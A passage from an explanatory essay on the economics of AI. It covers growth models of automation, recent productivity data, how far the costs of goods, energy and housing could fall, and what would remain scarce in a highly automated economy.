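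The formula compares two fixed situations, but machines would keep taking over new tasks, in research as well as production. Jones and Tonetti simulate this process. Better machines raise output, part of that output pays for research, and research makes machines better. Workers in the simulations move to whatever tasks remain.

One simulation assumes that machines keep gaining on people by 3.6 percentage points a year, as they have in American business since 1950. In the March version, growth rises from 2.0 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. The updated path Jones showed in May is about a tenth of a percentage point higher.

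The other simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they gained on people by 9.5 points a year. Jones calls this "Moore's Law everywhere", after the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. In the March version, growth came close to 10 percent a year by 2040. In the May update, growth rises from 4.7 percent in 2020 to 7.3 percent by 2030 and 13 percent by 2040, when income per person is about 3.2 times what the old trend would have produced. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs people.

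Both simulations end very differently if people always have to do a few percent of tasks. Growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. But in the simulation that continues history, the paths with and without this limit are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so during that time no one could tell from growth statistics alone which path the economy was on.

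Jones and Tonetti also study an intermediate case, where the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never gets there. One number, Φ (capital phi), then describes how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at a steady rate:

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, set at 1 percent a year. The cautious simulation, which continues historical trends, gives a Φ of 0.95, so long-run growth is 0.95 × 1 / 0.05, or 19 percent a year. Even this is close to explosive growth, although the economy takes a very long time to reach it. The computer simulation gives a Φ of about 2.

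A Φ of 0.95 is also uncomfortably close to the threshold. Jones and Tonetti offer an approximation that shows what it depends on:

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / initial growth

If people improve by 0.5 percent a year, firms automate 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the economy starts out growing at 3 percent, then an elasticity σ of 0.3 gives a Φ of about 1. With σ at 0.5 and the other inputs unchanged, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would eventually explode. The elasticity therefore affects both whether growth explodes and how long that takes.

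### Would AI obey the old numbers?

Jones and Tonetti took their inputs from decades in which most machines did one narrow job. Responding to the January version in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) wrote that there was nothing particularly "AI" about the model. He accepts it as an account of past automation but doubts that its parameters would still hold with AI. For example, scientists who use AI to search and combine earlier work might find ideas more easily than their predecessors did. The model also leaves out recursive self-improvement, because it does not separate AI research from other research.

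*AI and Scale* (2026) models an elasticity that changes as firms adopt computer vision, which is expensive to train but cheap to run and so pays off first for firms that can use it on a large scale. The model projects that 23 percent of firms, employing 60 percent of workers, will have adopted it by 2035. Over that period, the elasticity of substitution between labour and AI falls from above one to below one. This differs from Jones and Tonetti's σ, which measures substitution between tasks. Still, the result suggests that early adoption could make the rest of human work look easier for AI to replace than it is.

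Coey also argues that inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve machines at every task in the same proportion, whereas a real company would pay most for a way round whatever was holding it back. Jones strengthens this point by noting in his slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and American income per person still grew at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the internal combustion engine and the computer. Jones suggests that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing.

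Firms can also reorganise work so that a bottleneck no longer matters. Factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them around it, as Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*. Jones and Tonetti allow for this by treating a new method as a new procedure for an old task. Farmers, for instance, have tilled the soil by hand, with an ox and plough, and with a satellite-guided tractor. Their historical figures therefore already include the effects of past reorganisation. This is a good answer to the objection unless AI makes reorganisation much faster or removes the need for some tasks altogether.

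The model already largely covers the "digital workers" that Coey proposes adding. If they can do the bottleneck tasks, the economy is close to the model's case of full automation. If they can do only computer work, the table's column for cognitive work applies. His point about people and machines working together is stronger. In the model, better machines never make people better at human tasks, so people improve by only 0.5 percent a year, and this sets the long-run growth rate if some tasks always need them. If AI helped nurses and electricians improve by 3 percent a year, growth in that economy would settle at 3 percent. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

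The blogger behind Bayesian Investor heard Jones speak and, in a July 2026 post, disputed the model's timing but not its structure. He expects general-purpose robots that work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He thinks σ would then matter little, because the remaining weak links would mostly be things like energy rather than human labour. He also thinks Jones and Tonetti's model would produce similar forecasts if it used his dates.

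He is right that their data, which end between 2017 and 2023, could not show the effect of recent AI. But his own case relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which he extends to physical work. Those measurements mostly concern software, and a robot that can do a job in a laboratory is not yet a cheap, reliable product that millions of firms have bought.

The two sides also disagree about which tasks are essential. Jones and Tonetti list caring for a patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport as work that people might still do for decades. Bayesian Investor replies that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks the economy needs to grow, and that the rest will not hold it back. An economy could build ever more robots without any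 kindergartens, but GDP counts what people pay for, and rich people who already had every manufactured good they wanted might spend most of their money on care and teaching.

Jones is cautious even though he expects AI to be highly capable. In Stanford GSB's *Our AI Future* (2026), a podcast from June, he said that AI able to do everything the best software engineer does on a computer was either here already or would easily arrive within five years. According to the newsletter Future Economist, he acknowledged at a talk in Berkeley that technologists had been right about AI's progress over the last few years, but thought they might overlook obstacles to deploying it. In his slides, he gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the US defence research agency DARPA held a robot car race in 2005.

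He also accepts that full automation would remove the last weak link. His slides sum up the model as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!", and he adds that a change that takes 30 years instead of 5 can be just as large in the end. This answers anyone who takes weak links as proof that AI will never matter much. It does not refute Bayesian Investor, because growth would explode slowly only if robots and deployment are slow.

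### What productivity data show so far

US output per hour worked outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annualised rate of 3.6 percent, though only 0.3 percent in manufacturing (Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026)). The 3.6 percent rate means that output per hour rose by about 0.9 percent during the quarter. The yearly figure is a better guide because quarterly figures vary a lot.

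Growth of 2.1 percent is good by recent standards but not unusual by older ones. ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025) puts average growth in output per hour at 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6 percent since.

Some researchers attribute the improvement to AI. In *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reported the view that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 because firms were entering the "harvest phase" of a J-curve. In this theory, a new technology first lowers measured productivity while firms spend time and money learning to use it, then raises it.

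The timing fits this explanation poorly. In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, Syverson (2026) finds that output per hour has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, but the faster growth began when investment in AI was still small. It coincided with a rise in business formation and job changes during the recovery from the pandemic. Syverson does not rule out a contribution from AI but doubts that it was the only initial cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge AI's effect on productivity to be small so far and trace the recent pickup to causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

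Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD is more sceptical still. Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment, and total factor productivity corrects for this. In a Chinese business report from July (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*), Mihov said that the gains of 2024 and 2025 had not come from higher total factor productivity, and that he calculated a negative figure for 2026. He was speaking before the strong third quarter.

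AI has had a clearer effect on spending. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how much data centre construction has raised GDP. In November he put the increase at only about 0.3 percent, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the figure to about 0.6 percent. These effects come from people and firms buying more, and they could reverse if share prices fell. Furman left out any gain in what the economy can produce, and called the signs of such a gain "debatable and not large".

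In July, Feng reported Furman's guess that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. Furman expected annual growth in output per hour to rise from about 1.5 percent to 2.5 percent, not to the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

Limited use explains part of the small effect. Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI only lightly or not at all. Furman says that most companies have not really started, some have hired people to work out how to use AI but have seen no gains yet, and perhaps 10 percent have already made large gains. If the others could copy that 10 percent, productivity would rise a good deal even if AI stopped improving. But the early successes may be in the kinds of business that suit AI best.

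Economists' forecasts from 2024 already differed widely. Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks AI would affect by the likely cost savings and concluded that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage point a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points. The next table compares these forecasts with the later ones.

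| Forecast | What it implies for the United States in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 point a year of extra productivity growth |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.7 points a year of extra productivity growth |
| Jones and Tonetti, history continued | Income per person growing by about 2 percent a year |
| Jones, "Moore's Law everywhere" | Income per person growing by about 6 percent a year |
| Bayesian Investor | Little visible effect before capable robots arrive around 2030 |

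"Moore's Law everywhere" is already far from the data, because machines across the economy have not been improving like computers since 2020. It was meant as an extreme, though, and one could restart it from a later year. If most of the gain came after 2022, Furman's half a point in total is closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Aghion and Bunel's. But Acemoglu wrote before AI agents could do long pieces of work on their own, so his estimate may prove too low for the rest of the decade even if it has held up so far.

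Current growth of about 2 percent is equally consistent with a continuation of the historical trend and with Bayesian Investor's forecast, because he expects large effects only after robots can do most physical work. The two forecasts should start to differ in the early 2030s. For growth to reach 30 percent by 2040, it would have to rise above its 2 percent trend within a few years of the robots' arrival, while Jones and Tonetti's cautious simulation would still show growth below 2.5 percent.

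## Can the cost of making things fall almost to zero?

Particular goods could become almost free even if total output grew slowly. Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated in *Seven Centuries of Energy Services* (2006) that the price of artificial light in Britain fell to less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level by 2000, while income per person rose only about fifteenfold. A post-scarcity economy would need large falls in the prices of most goods, including food and housing.

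### Goods that have become nearly free

Jeremy Rifkin, an American writer on technology, argued in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014) that competition pushes firms to keep cutting their marginal costs. The internet had already brought the marginal cost of music, news and video close to zero, because one more copy of a song takes only a little storage and electricity. Rifkin expected networked sensors, renewable energy and 3D printing to do the same for power and physical goods. But each 3D-printed chair still requires raw material, unlike a copy of a song, which is pure information.

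Light is a better test, because producing it takes fuel and equipment. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality*, traced the price of light back to Babylonian times. Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now* gives his figures for 1,000 lumen-hours, about what a modern household bulb produces in 75 minutes.

| Period | Work needed to buy 1,000 lumen-hours |
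|---|---|
| Paleolithic | 58 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours |
| 1900 | 13 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.4 seconds |

Official price indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus calculated that they overstated the growth in its price since 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600. His measure, the hours of work needed to buy a given amount of light, reflects both cheaper light and higher pay, so it could not be used in an economy where nobody worked for pay.

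As light became cheaper, people used far more of it. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that British consumption per person rose 6,500-fold, so spending on light may have doubled even as its price fell steeply.

Solar panels show how prices can fall as an industry grows. According to Max Roser's *Why did renewables become so cheap so fast?* (2020), a panel cost $106 per watt in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. The price fell by about 20 percent each time total installed capacity doubled. At that rate, another tenfold fall would take about ten doublings, or some 1,300 times as much capacity. A solar farm also needs land, wiring and installation, which do not all get cheaper at the same pace.

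The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen even faster. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test cost $20 per million tokens (word fragments) to use in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that such prices were falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test.

Much of the fall in cost comes from models that need less computing for the same work, but the computing itself can become more expensive. Patel points out that an H100, a widely used AI chip, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, because better models make each hour of use more valuable.

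### Machines that copy themselves

The strongest claim about falling costs concerns machines that can copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined molecular "assemblers" that would build almost anything atom by atom, including other assemblers. In 2005, the British engineer Adrian Bowyer began RepRap, a more modest project to build a 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts.

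Bowyer argued that anyone who owned a self-copying machine could make copies and undercut other sellers. Competition would then push the prices of the machine and everything it could make down to little more than the cost of materials and energy. Supply would also grow quickly. If every machine copied itself once a week, one machine would become more than a billion after thirty weeks, as long as the materials lasted.

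The argument weakens if the machine cannot make all of its own parts. RepRap owners have to buy motors and chips, so the printer cannot become cheaper than those components. Somebody also has to pay for the design. Bowyer gave his away, but a company that had spent millions on a design would want the money back.

An entire industrial economy makes all of its own parts, though so far only with human workers. *The AI industrial explosion*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, calculates how fast such an economy could copy itself if robots and AI replaced those workers. It uses US government tables that record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others. If the economy reinvested everything, it would double in about 1.2 years with factories running as hard as they could in a national emergency, or in nine months if they ran nonstop. These figures allow for construction delays and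 more expensive mining but assume no new technology beyond the robots and AI.

They do assume cheap and capable robots. The series prices a robot body at $30,000. If it worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour, it would save $720 a day and pay for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is harder to estimate. The central estimate is that one $425,000 AI server, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers who each cost $70,000 a year, and so pay for itself in under three weeks. But the estimated range for how much computing matches a human brain spans a factor of 10,000. If the work needed 100 times as much computing as the central estimate, the server would take almost five years to pay for itself.

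Rapid copying would also create an opportunity cost that Bowyer's argument leaves out. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, £1,000 worth of machinery could produce about £800 worth of new machinery in a year. An owner who used it to bake bread instead would give up that £800, so the bread would have to earn at least as much to be worth baking. Consumer goods could therefore stay expensive for as long as machinery kept multiplying this quickly.

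Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, similarly expects the prices of physical goods to rise in the first few years, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. He expects goods to become "exponentially cheap" eventually.

### Taking the labour out of a house

If machines did all the work, how much of a product's price would disappear? *Cost of Constructing a Home* (2025), from the National Association of Home Builders, an American trade group, breaks down the price of new single-family houses. The average house sold for about $665,000. Construction accounted for 64.4 percent of the price, the finished lot for 13.7 percent and the builder's profit for 11 percent. The rest covered overheads, sales commission, financing and marketing.

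The survey breaks construction costs down by stage, such as foundations and framing, so it doesn't separate wages from materials. The calculation below therefore assumes that 40 percent of construction cost pays for on-site work, and that overheads, commission and marketing are all labour.

The cost of materials includes labour too. Miners, lorry drivers and factory workers helped produce the window that a builder buys, and other people made the machines they used. The economist Phil Trammell told Patel that capital receives only about 50 percent of the value of US computers and electronics across the whole supply chain, so about half still goes to labour. FRED's *Computer and Electronic Products*, an official data series for the industry alone, gives a lower capital share, 14 to 22 percent from 1987 to 2000, because it leaves out the capital that suppliers use.

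Trammell's figure of one half is a reasonable guess for building materials, though the true figure will vary. Amounts in the table are per $100 of today's price.

| Part of the price | Today | Without direct labour | Without labour in materials either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished lot | 13.7 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Materials and equipment | 38.6 | 38.6 | 19.3 |
| Work on site | 25.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Overheads, commission, marketing | 9.3 | 0 | 0 |
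| Financing and profit | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Total | 99.9 | 64.8 | 45.5 |

Free labour would reduce the price to about $303,000, but robots are not quite free. At the costs given in *The AI industrial explosion*, about 15 cents' worth of robots and computing equipment can replace $1 of annual wages. If the equipment lasted three years, it would add back nearly $3 per $100 before interest and electricity.

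The remaining costs are land, energy, raw materials and the return on capital. The return on capital could shrink further, because robots would also build the sawmills and cement works, and the owner of a cheaper cement works needs less income from it to recover the investment. If the costs in the last two non-zero rows, materials and financing with profit, both fell by another nine tenths, the house would cost about $112,000, and the lot would make up four fifths of the price. Robots could cheaply build the roads and pipes included in a finished lot, but they cannot make more land near a city centre.

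So even with generous assumptions, this house becomes about six times cheaper, whereas light became thousands of times cheaper. The price of a house in central London or San Francisco would fall less, because land makes up much more of it.

### Why a cheap copy can have a high price

For many goods, the marginal cost is already low and most of the expense comes before the first sale. If a firm spends F on development, sells n copies and pays c to make each one, it breaks even at a price of:

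price = F / n + c

Suppose a drug costs £1 billion to develop and £1 per dose to make. If the company sells 10 million doses, it has to charge £101 per dose to break even. At £1 per dose, it would cover its manufacturing costs but recover none of the development cost. If it sells a billion doses, the break-even price falls to £2. Popular goods can therefore sell for close to their marginal cost, but a drug for a rare disease cannot unless a government or charity pays for the research.

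AI models also have this cost structure. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes them as expensive to develop but cheap to replicate. Unlike songs, they also need chip time and electricity for every answer.

A firm with no close competitor may charge more than the break-even price. Suppose a product has no buyers at £100 and gains one for every pound the price falls. If each copy costs £10 to make, the most profitable price is £55. If the cost drops to zero, the most profitable price is £50, so the buyer gets only £5 of the £10 saving.

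Trammell makes a related argument in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run* (2026). He notes that, apart from true commodities, each firm's product differs somewhat from the others, and the firm makes the most profitable quantity rather than as much as it can. Competition can still reduce what a firm earns. Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, as other companies introduced new drinks. Patents and deliberate restrictions on supply can keep such competitors out.

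AI could also cut the fixed costs. If AI agents wrote a program for £1,000 instead of £1 million, its break-even price would fall a thousandfold, and some users would have their own version made. The cost of developing drugs is harder to cut because researchers have to follow patients for months or years to see whether a treatment is safe. Volunteers already cover the fixed cost of some goods, such as free software, which is then given away.

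### Energy and raw materials

Even in Bowyer's version, buyers would pay for materials and energy. Chemistry sets a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, and according to the fourth part of *The AI industrial explosion*, the best iron and aluminium plants already use about twice that minimum. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes roughly 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, which costs $750 at $50 per megawatt-hour. Reducing that to a few dollars would require much cheaper electricity, because better smelters could not save enough energy.

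Cheaper electricity is plausible. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as their manufacture used. The series describes a system of very thin panels, built to last only one year, that might do so in about ten days, even with storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line. It depends on abundant robot labour and on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale. Binder finds that, with today's methods, replacing fossil fuels would lengthen an automated economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two.

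Some metals would get harder to mine. Average copper ore contained about 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains 0.5 percent now. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that an economy ten times today's size would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent copper, and that each tonne of copper would need 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

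Manufacturers could avoid much of this problem by switching to aluminium, which is far more plentiful and conducts electricity well enough for most uses. Mining also makes up about 1 percent of US output, according to Binder, so tripling its cost would add only a few percent to the cost of everything else. Oil is scarcer, and building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use most of what remains.

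### How long could energy use keep growing?

Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (trillion watts). Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 173,500 terawatts, and the planet reflects 30 percent of it and absorbs some 121,500. That is about 6,750 times current human use. If energy use grows at the same rate g as output, the years until the two are equal are:

years = ln 6,750 / ln(1 + g)

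This gives 445 years at 2 percent growth and 34 years at 30 percent. World energy use grew by about 2 percent a year between 1975 and 2015, according to *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications* (2018).

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, however efficiently they use it, and the Earth can get rid of heat only by radiating it into space. The heat it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people released as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun, the Earth would have to radiate twice as much, so its absolute temperature would have to rise by a factor of 2^(1/4), or 1.19. That would raise the average surface temperature from 15°C to almost 70°C. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) also gives a rise of about 50 degrees.

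The next table applies the same formula to other milestones. The formula leaves out clouds, water vapour and greenhouse gases, so a real planet would probably become uninhabitable sooner.

| Milestone | Multiple of today's energy use | Years at 2 percent | Years at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's use | 10 | 116 | 9 |
| Waste heat alone warms the surface by 1°C | 94 | 230 | 17 |
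| Equal to absorbed sunlight | 6,750 | 445 | 34 |
| Surface reaches 100°C | 12,200 | 475 | 36 |
| Equal to the Sun's whole output | 21 trillion | 1,550 | 117 |

*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calls the 100°C point the "Kelvin Limit". The physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed a slightly higher growth rate, calculated that we would reach it in just over 400 years. UC San Diego, where Murphy works, says he meant this as a demonstration that such growth must stop, not as a forecast.

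Ground-based solar power would add less heat than fusion or fossil fuels, because sunlight that hits a panel would mostly have warmed the ground anyway. But it cannot supply more energy than arrives as sunlight. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) concludes that energy use growing by about 1 percent a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy came from its star or from the planet itself.

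These limits are a serious objection to explosive growth lasting generations, but hardly to post-scarcity. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use rose tenfold, it would equal 0.15 percent of absorbed sunlight, and its heat would warm the surface by about a tenth of a degree. If the energy came from fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would be a much bigger problem than the heat.

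### Can value grow without more energy?

Economists often reply that output measures value, and value need not rise in proportion to energy use. A new drug can be worth far more than an old one without taking more energy to make. Trammell went further, telling Epoch AI that real GDP "is not a quantity." Statisticians use prices to combine very different goods, so GDP can rise because people have better things rather than more things.

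Murphy doubts that this can go on forever. *Limits to Economic Growth* (2022), a blog post about his work, gives lighting as an example. Its efficiency improved about a thousandfold over 500 years, but LEDs now turn roughly 30 percent of their electricity into light, so only about a threefold gain remains. In *Can Economic Growth Last* (2011), Murphy considers an economy that keeps growing after its energy use stops growing. Energy would have to become a vanishing share of spending, even though everyone would still depend on it. He finds this implausible, since anyone with a modest income could then buy the whole supply.

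Efficiency gains may not reduce energy use. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points to the rebound effect, in which people use more of something as it becomes cheaper. The growth in British lighting fits that pattern.

The economists' reply works much better for slow growth than for explosive growth. If output grew by 2 percent a year, energy use would stay flat as long as the value produced per unit of energy also rose by 2 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, value per unit of energy would have to rise almost fourteenfold in a decade to keep energy use flat. It might rise that fast for a while if the economy shifted towards software or medicine, but not if the economy were doubling its stock of factories and robots.

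Factories could also move to space, where they could collect sunlight that misses the Earth and radiate their heat directly away from it. This would help with machines and materials that stay in space, but energy beamed down for use on Earth would still warm the planet. Moving to space would also only postpone the limit. Murphy (2011), in *Galactic-scale energy*, calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would require the energy of the whole Milky Way within a few thousand years.

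### The limits that apply now

Shortages of electricity connections and parts limit AI companies long before they could use enough energy to boil the oceans. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects data centres to double their electricity use by 2030. That would bring their average use to about 0.11 terawatts, less than 1 percent of current world energy use. Yet the agency finds that tight supplies of gas turbines, transformers and advanced chips already limit how fast data centres can expand. The growing number of planned projects is also straining planning and regulatory systems, which delays grid connections.

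Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70 percent that year and that high-bandwidth memory chips were in short supply. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, were waiting for grid connections worldwide. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that better use of existing grids and more flexible rules could make room for up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects.

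Companies can build more transformer and memory factories, so most of these shortages should ease within years. But they show that demand can exceed supply even while the cost of each AI answer is falling. Binder expects an economy with AGI to need about four years to double its electricity generation for the first time, because power stations take so much equipment to build.

### Which goods could become nearly free?

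Whether the cost of making a good can fall almost to zero depends mainly on what is left in its price once machines do the work. The last column assumes that automation is complete and the initial investment boom has passed.

| Type of good | What remains in the price | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Music files, ordinary software, simple AI answers | A little storage, chip time and electricity | Close to zero once somebody has paid the fixed costs |
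| Food, clothes, furniture, household machines | Energy, materials, some land and the return on capital | Cheap, but not free |
| New drugs, advanced AI models, major films | Development costs and any profit the seller can charge | Cheap to copy, but often expensive to buy |
| Houses | Mostly the land | Much cheaper on plentiful land, little cheaper in crowded cities |
| Oil and well-placed land | Payment for a limited supply | No general fall, and possibly a rise |

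Food and clothing could plausibly become as easy to afford as tap water if capable robots became cheap, and they would not have to be free to meet the definition of post-scarcity. Housing is the hardest basic need to include in this prediction, because cheaper labour does not make the land under a house cheaper.

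## What would still be scarce if machines made almost everything?

Land is the clearest example of what would stay scarce if machines did all the work. High places in any ranking, political authority and other people's time would also be limited, because no factory can make more of them. Compute is harder to classify, since factories can make more chips. How expensive these things become depends on what people do with the money they save on everything else.

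### Land and location

Abundance could make ordinary building land less scarce. Robots could reclaim some land from the sea and build upwards elsewhere, and faster transport would put more land within reach of cities. If trains ran twice as fast in every direction, the area within half an hour of a city centre would quadruple. But solar farms, mines and data centres might use up the land gained.

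Land in particular places would still be scarce, because machines could not make more plots overlooking the same park. Buyers value such a plot for what surrounds it. As output grew, they would have more money to bid for the same number of plots.

### Positional goods and political authority

A positional good is one that people value for rank or exclusivity, so not everyone can have it. The British economist Fred Hirsch popularized the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He compared the competition for such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A degree, for example, helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants lack one. If a country doubles its number of graduates, it gains knowledge, but no more people can be first in line for good jobs.

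People seem to value exclusivity even when they can't show it off. Alex Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, and Kristóf Madarász tested this in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023). Participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others could not buy it. They were anonymous, so they could not be trying to impress anyone, and the exclusion was random, so they could not infer anything about the product's quality from it. Machines could copy the product endlessly, but every copy would reduce the value that comes from its exclusivity.

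Political authority is strictly positional, because one person's larger share leaves a smaller share for everyone else. A parliament with 600 seats still has 600 votes if the economy grows tenfold. AI could help a government consult more people, but it could not give two opponents the final say on the same question. Phil Trammell told Patel that he expects the custom of reserving lawmaking and judging for humans to be temporary, because more efficient political systems run by AI would probably outcompete the others. In that case, people might no longer hold political authority, though it would be just as scarce.

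### Human attention and care

An hour of someone's undivided attention takes an hour of that person's life. For people to receive three hours of it a day on average, they must also give three hours on average. A few rich people can each have a staff of ten, but not everyone can. Having more children would not help, because each new person can give attention but also wants to receive it.

Machines can free up some human attention, for instance by filling in a nurse's forms. They could also replace it if people accepted a machine's attention instead. Human attention will therefore stay scarce mainly in relational goods, goods or services that people value partly because a human provides them.

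Imas, who is also director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, gave Patel the example of a doctor. Software might do the paperwork and make the diagnosis, but the job would survive if patients would pay extra to hear the result from a person. Travellers stopped using horses because they cared only about the journey. People would keep their jobs only where replacing them made the result less valuable to the buyer.

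### The Baumol effect and its opposite

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and minutes to perform as it did when it was written, yet musicians' pay has risen along with everyone else's. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which goods whose productivity grows slowly rise in relative price and take up a growing share of spending.

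Suppose a village has 40 hours of work to divide each week, and making a chair and cutting someone's hair each take an hour. A chair and a haircut cost the same. Then new tools let a worker make ten chairs an hour. A haircut now costs as much as ten chairs, because a barber who earned less than a chair-maker would switch to making chairs. How the villagers split their spending between chairs and haircuts then depends on how many chairs they want.

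| | Chairs | Haircuts | Haircuts' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new tools | 20 | 20 | 50 percent |
| Afterwards, if villagers want 40 chairs | 40 | 36 | 90 percent |
| Afterwards, if villagers want 350 chairs | 350 | 5 | 12.5 percent |

With 40 chairs, the village shows the Baumol effect. Haircuts take up most of its spending, although the villagers are better off, with more of both goods than before. With 350 chairs, spending on chairs instead grows as they get cheaper. Economists often call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

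The two cases differ in the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises when the price falls by one percent. If it is below one, total spending on the good falls as it gets cheaper. Food is an example, since people can eat only so much. According to Imas's April 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now.

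Changes in relative prices explain only part of such shifts. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attributed more than 75 percent of the movement between sectors to rising incomes, which changed what people wanted.

Full automation would also remove one cause of the Baumol effect. In the village, the barber's pay rises because chair-makers earn more. If machines made every chair, barbers could no longer threaten to leave for the workshop. Haircuts would then stay expensive only if people wanted more of them than barbers were willing to give, and the supply of barbers might grow as millions of former office workers looked for that kind of work.

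### Computing, cheap for decades and now dearer

Computing has so far behaved more like food than like coal. On Jones and Tonetti's figures, its share of US income has shrunk to about 3 percent, despite enormous growth in the number of transistors. For the share not to have risen, the value of each extra transistor must have fallen steeply. Trammell suggested to Patel a pessimistic version of Moore's law, in which the value of computation halves every 18 months because people keep running out of good uses for it.

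Old chips normally lose value, but AI may have changed this. The H100 chip has become more expensive to rent even though, as Patel points out, newer chips are better and the world has far more computing capacity. Demand must therefore have grown faster than supply. Chip factories can add to the supply, but every improvement in AI also gives people new reasons to use it.

The rental price alone can't show whether computing will take a growing share of income, because the share depends on price multiplied by quantity. A shortage of a few years would also look much like a permanent change while it lasted.

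### When does cheap production make land dearer?

If machine-made goods get cheaper, people may spend the savings on bidding up the price of land, or they may buy many more machine-made goods. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, derives a rule for which of these happens. The model has three things to consume:

- an automated good, which machines make out of a basic resource such as energy
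- a good in fixed supply, such as land
- the basic resource itself, which people can also consume directly.

There are M units of the resource, and prices are measured in it. The automated good costs q per unit, and people buy X units of it. Making them uses up qX of the resource and leaves M − qX to consume directly.

Song assumes logarithmic preferences for land and for the resource, which means that doubling either one always adds the same amount of satisfaction. An extra unit of land is then worth β / s to someone who already has s units, and an extra unit of the resource is worth γ / z to someone who has z. The weights β (beta) and γ (gamma) measure how much people care about each. If land rents for p per unit, a sensible buyer adjusts spending until the last unit of money brings the same satisfaction either way:

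β / (p × s) = γ / z

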